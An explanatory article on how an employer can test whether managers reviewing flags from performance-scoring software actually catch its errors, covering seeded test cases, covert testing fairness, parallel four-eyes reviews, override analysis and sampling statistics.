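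Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence of whether someone had found the silent defect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they found it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured reviewers' activity by keystrokes could therefore easily rate the better review lower. But time is only a rough guide, since fixing a defect also takes time.

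After the first three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had done. They then resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks led them to recognise the defect more often, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Their confidence was no better a guide than before. They also seemed to lose their vigilance quickly. They found half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, a company would do better to spread its seeded errors over the year than to run one annual test.

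The participants could rerun a program with new inputs until it failed, but a manager reviewing an appraisal can't rerun a worker's week. Nobody's job or goodwill depended on the participants' verdicts either. The share of defects that people resolved also ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so neither 28% nor 51% is a forecast for managers. Because the rate varies so much by task, a company that tests its oversight with seeded errors could get almost any catch rate it liked by choosing easy or hard ones.

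### Whether covert tests are fair

*Human review*, a toolkit from the UK regulator, the ICO, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. A completely secret test is the most realistic, because people tend to take more care when they know they are being tested. But managers who discover the test may feel their employer has set a trap, and then treat every odd case as a trick instead of asking the worker about it.

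A reasonable compromise is to tell managers that test cases will arrive during the year, without saying when, and to show them the correct answer soon after each one. The cases should count as completed work, so that a careful review doesn't make the manager look slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and, where reviewers are measured on throughput, making sure that overriding the system doesn't damage their careers.

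The company should not discipline a manager over 20 test cases. Her score from so small a sample would have a range of more than 40 points, and relying on it would repeat the mistake she is supposed to catch in her team's scores. The EDPS warns against making overseers scapegoats when something goes wrong, and recommends looking for the causes in the tools, alerts and procedures. Under the Dutch regulator's draft, responsibility likewise should not lie solely with the person reviewing the decision, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

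A badly run test can harm workers. If the company plants a false low score under a real employee's name, her manager may remember it long after learning that it was invented. Test cases should therefore come from another department's old records, with the names changed, and the software must not be able to send a warning letter or reduce a bonus because of them. These precautions are worth taking even though they make the cases a little easier to recognise as tests. Managers also spend time on test cases that they could spend on real flags, which is a good reason to agree the number of test cases with workers' representatives.

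### Checking real decisions

A second person can review a sample of real cases without seeing the score or the first manager's decision. The EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", under which two people review the same case. In the sequential version, the second person confirms or challenges the first decision, which suits cases where there is time to deliberate. In the parallel version, neither person knows what the other decided, so the first judgement can't influence the second. The parallel version is better for measuring accuracy. If 50 managers each review seven scores a week, repeating a tenth of the reviews would take about 29 hours a week.

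Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of cases, and about 6% of those agreements will be wrong. The share of wrong agreements will be higher if both rely on the same incomplete timesheet. The company therefore needs a careful reference assessment, including a talk with the worker, for the cases where the reviewers disagree and a few where they agree.

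Seeded flags and repeated reviews of flagged workers do not reveal missed cases, so the company also needs its random sample of unflagged workers. Suppose it examines 300 of the 912 or so, which would take 250 hours, and finds three who are below the standard. Its best estimate is then nine missed cases among the 912, but the true number could plausibly be from three to about 23. If the assessors can also make mistakes, some of the three may not be missed cases. The EDPS adds that sampling usually finds harm only after it has happened, and that it does not benefit people outside the sample. It recommends making samples representative of different groups and applying closer scrutiny where the risk is high.

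Comparing overrides takes much less work. If managers log each override and their reasons, as the ICO expects, an analyst can compare in a few hours how often they raise and lower scores, and how much evidence they record for each kind of change. In its work on recruitment, the ICO found that hiring managers weighed up the responses of successful candidates but rubber-stamped the rejection of those with low scores. Managers could be treating a company's flags the same way, and an average for all reviews might not show it.

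The analyst can also compare managers, or groups of workers. If managers overturn 60% of the flags on day workers and 40% of those on night workers, they may be favouring the day shift, or the software may be making more mistakes about day workers. With 50 flags in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 19 points. The company can use the comparison to decide where to send its second reviewers, but not to determine whether the managers or the software were right. Comparing some groups, such as people with a disability, may also require sensitive data.

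Checking workers' later performance also takes little effort, but it is slow. Of the workers whose flags the careful manager overturned, 27% were actually below the standard, compared with 46% for the careless manager. If the software's errors are independent from month to month, it will again flag about 25% of the workers the careful manager cleared and 39% of those the careless manager cleared.

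But if the wrong flags come from missing records, they will recur every month. The software will then flag 95% of the careful manager's group again and 91% of the careless manager's, so the better manager will look slightly worse. The company should therefore judge later work by a different measure, such as audited files. Even then, it can't see the later work of people it dismissed, and coaching may have changed how the others work.

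### What the results should change

The company should decide what results it will accept before it sees them, because otherwise it could easily call any catch rate good enough. The ICO asks for a written test plan with a sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances, and for the results to go to senior management.

If managers find most seeded errors but second reviewers keep discovering wrong flags that the managers left in place, the likely problem is that the records contain evidence of the seeded errors but not of the real ones. In that case, improving the records will help more than training the managers.

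If managers miss errors that are visible in the records, they may have too many cases. The company can test this by randomly choosing half of its 50 managers to receive fewer cases for a month and planting four errors in every manager's cases. With 100 planted errors in each half, the company would usually detect a 20-point rise in the catch rate but could easily miss a 5-point rise. If fewer cases make no difference, the managers may not know the scoring rules well enough.

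Some managers will find errors in strangers' records but still clear correct flags on their own staff. More training on the formula is unlikely to help them, because they can already spot errors. Someone from outside the team should review any of their flags that could lead to a worker losing pay or a job. A manager who can't tell wrong flags from correct ones, even with good records and enough time, needs the same outside review. The company should also have someone else repeat that manager's past reviews, because they may still be affecting workers.

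Even good reviewers cannot always make up for faulty software. Of the 42 flags the careful manager kept, 14 are wrong. If each flag led to a warning letter, one letter in three would go to someone who had met the standard. The EDPS says that human oversight should not serve as a safety net that justifies using a defective system, and the ICO suggests having a manual process ready in case reviewers find a serious fault. An employer whose reviewers miss this many errors should stop using the score for discipline until it has repaired the software and tested it again. It might keep the score as a reason to ask someone how the week went, since a wrong flag then leads only to a short conversation.
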